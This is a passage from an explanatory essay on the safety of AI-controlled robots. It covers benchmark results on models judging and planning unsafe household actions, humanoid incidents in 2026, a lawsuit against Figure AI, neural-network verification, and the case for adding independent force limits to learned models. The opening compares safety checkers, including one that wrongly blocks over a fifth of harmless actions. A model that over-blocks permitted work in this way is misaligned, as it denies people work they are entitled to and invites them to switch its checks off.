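| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.6% | 21.4% | 63.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 2.6% | 16.0% | 53.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 21.6% | 10.4% | 44.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 8.2% | 6.6% | 31.3% |

Gemini-3-pro missed the fewest unsafe actions but also blocked more than a fifth of the harmless ones. If it wrongly blocked steps at that rate, independently, throughout a 21-step task, about the average length here, only one harmless plan in 220 would get through. Real errors would not be independent. Most everyday actions should also be easier to judge, because the test concentrated on actions whose safety depends on details. Still, people are likely to disable a checker that keeps interrupting, and Uber introduced its one-second delay in response to false alarms.

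Recognising a hazard is easier than planning around it. Qwen3-32B judged 92.6 per cent of single actions correctly, the best overall score, but fewer than a third of its plans were both safe and successful. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, describes the same gap in earlier tests.

With no safety advice, only 35.8 per cent of Gemini-3-pro's plans were both safe and successful. That figure more than doubled when the researchers gave it examples of safe plans, written guidelines and a chance to revise. For GPT-5-mini, the chance to revise raised the share of safe plans from 61 to 70 per cent but cut the share of completed tasks from 80 to 61 per cent. A planner can also seem safe because it achieves little. The small model Qwen3-4B produced hazard-free plans 59 per cent of the time but completed only 22 per cent of its tasks.

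These figures overstate the danger to people, because Farag and colleagues also counted dirty plates and open cupboards as hazards. With its best prompt, Gemini-3-pro produced unsafe plans about 15 per cent of the time. In 62 per cent of those plans, the only hazards were ones left at the end, so about 6 per cent of all plans had a hazard during the task. Hazards left at the end can still be serious, such as a stove left on. All nine models date from before 2026, so the newest ones may do better.

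*GuardianBench* (2026) tests whether models detect that an instruction can make a safe scene dangerous. It pairs each scene with one safe and one unsafe instruction, and a model has to judge both correctly. The main models mostly approved both instructions, and on average they judged 24.1 per cent of pairs correctly, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing.

Tests of models that control the robot's movements directly are also discouraging. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) reports that these models often do something unsafe while completing a task, and that changing the scene or the camera image reduces safety far more than rewording the request does. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026), a Tsinghua University test of ten models, describes their operational safety under strict constraints as largely unverified.

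### Kicks, falls and a lawsuit

Several humanoids hit people or fell in 2026, apparently without any attacker. In June one kicked a small child in the stomach at a public show. Prada (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration*, reports that engineers maintained the robot was working "as intended". Kowal (2026), in *Robot kopnął dziecko podczas pokazu*, describes the kick as an accident that ended well, during a martial arts display in China. If the engineers are right, better software for the kick itself would not have helped. The child was too close to a kicking robot, and a fence would have prevented the injury.

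In August a robot training for a competition in China ran into a wall, fell on its back and gave off a shower of sparks, according to *This Has to Be the Most Amazing Robot Death We’ve Ever Seen* (Landymore, 2026). *Un robot devient fou et se déchaîne (encore) sur un humain* (Filankembo, 2026) reports that a humanoid in China kicked and punched an engineer the following month. *KI-Roboter kickt Fernsteuerung aus Hand von Entwickler* (Heute, 2026) describes what seems to be the same event, in which the robot kicked the remote control out of a developer's hand. If that remote was also the means of stopping the robot, the robot could reach the device meant to stop it.

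None of these reports establishes that a learned controller caused the movement. The cause is clearer in a 2025 case, in which a Unitree H1 belonging to REK, an American company that stages robot fights, thrashed violently while hanging from a stand. REK's chief executive, Cix Liv, said the team had switched on the whole-body controller while the robot's feet were off the ground. A controller that has learned to balance by pushing against the floor may keep making larger corrections when there is no floor. A simple switch in each foot could have prevented the controller from starting.

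These videos are weak evidence of how often humanoids hurt people, since nobody publishes the hours that humanoids work without incident. Videos of a robot attacking an engineer also attract far more viewers than videos of one standing still.

In November 2025 Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at the American company Figure AI, sued the company in a federal court in California. Gruendel alleges that Figure dismissed him after he warned its leaders that its humanoid robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull. He also alleges that a malfunctioning robot cut a gash about 6 millimetres deep in a steel refrigerator door while an employee stood nearby. Figure denies the allegations and says it dismissed him for poor performance. If Gruendel is right about the robots' strength, they could hit a person with much more force than the ISO/TS 15066 limits allow.

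Other makers describe their safeguards in general terms. Google DeepMind proposed several layers of protection when it introduced its Gemini Robotics models in March 2025. Engineers can connect the models to conventional controllers that avoid collisions and limit force, and the models assess whether a request is safe. DeepMind also published a set of test questions about physical dangers. The humanoid maker 1X emphasises the soft body and low weight of its home robot NEO. At about 30 kilograms, NEO would still release about 200 joules if its centre of mass fell 0.7 metres. Like Agility's account of Digit 5, these accounts describe designs and tests, but a regulator would also need to know the rate of dangerous failures per hour of use.

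### How large a network can engineers verify?

Engineers can prove safety properties of some small networks. The best-known example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Researchers trained 45 networks to replace a table of more than 2 gigabytes listing the best manoeuvre for each situation. Each network has 300 artificial neurons and only five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that most of these networks never advise "clear of conflict" in a defined range of situations where another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

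A small example shows why such proofs become difficult. In many networks, a neuron outputs the number it receives if that number is positive, and 0 otherwise. Suppose one neuron receives *x* and another receives −*x*, where *x* is between −1 and 1, and the network adds their outputs. The sum is at most 1, because the two outputs are never both positive. A quick estimate that adds the maximum output of each neuron gives 2. To prove that the maximum is 1, a verification program can consider positive and negative values of *x* separately. Every further neuron can double the number of cases, so 300 neurons could produce as many as 2^300, a number with 91 digits. Good programs rule out most of these cases in large groups instead of checking each one.

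Researchers compare these programs in a yearly competition. For one series of problems in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), the fastest programs took about six seconds to find an input that made a network break its rule. Earlier competitions included an image classifier with about 138 million parameters. For such networks, the programs usually try to prove that small changes to one particular picture will not change its label. A robot's camera takes many pictures a second, and a proof about one picture doesn't cover the next.

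The largest version of RT-2 had 55 billion parameters, about 400 times as many as that classifier. Even if verification programs improved enough to handle it, somebody would have to define a safe action for every possible camera image. This is feasible for ACAS Xu because each input is a physical quantity, but nobody can describe a sleeping child as a range of pixel values. For now, engineers can prove far more about a small limiter that receives the network's commands than about the network itself.

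### Permanent error or better judgement?

Learned control strengthens the case for inevitable failure in one respect. Programmers can often fix an ordinary bug by correcting a line of code, then prove that the error is gone. A neural network has no such line to correct, and more training may remove one mistake but create another. Neither tests nor proofs cover every situation a robot will meet, so on this view developers can make dangerous errors rarer but can never show that they have eliminated them.

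The opposing view is that judgement could have prevented some accidents, such as the Uber crash in Tempe and the Cruise crash in San Francisco. In both cases programmers had written rules for the situations they expected. A model with a broader understanding of streets might have recognised that the person was in danger without a rule for that exact situation. The same ability could help a robot avoid giving someone the wrong medicine or microwaving a metal spoon, mistakes that limits on speed and force don't prevent.

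The benchmarks give this view some support, because the best model produced safe and successful plans about five times as often as the worst under its best prompt. Waymo's cars use neural networks extensively and have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, which shows that learned software is compatible with a low rate of injury. But the cars also rely on several kinds of sensors, detailed maps and a restricted area, so their record can't show how safe a home robot with a similar network would be.

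However, fewer mistakes per task may not mean fewer injuries. If the rate of dangerous choices per task halves every year while the number of tasks doubles, the number of dangerous choices stays the same.

Makers can gain from using both a better model and an independent limit, because the model can make fewer dangerous choices and the limit can make most of the remaining ones harmless. Suppose a model makes a dangerous choice in one task out of 10,000, and a force limit makes 99 out of 100 such choices harmless. One task in a million would then injure someone. This calculation works for accidents if the 99 per cent was measured on the model's actual mistakes, but it does not work for attacks, because an attacker would look for the one choice in 100 that the limit does not cover.

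Retraining can change the robot's behaviour in any task, so the old model's test record is only a rough guide to whether the new one would be safe without the limit. Makers may still be tempted to relax the limit as the model improves.
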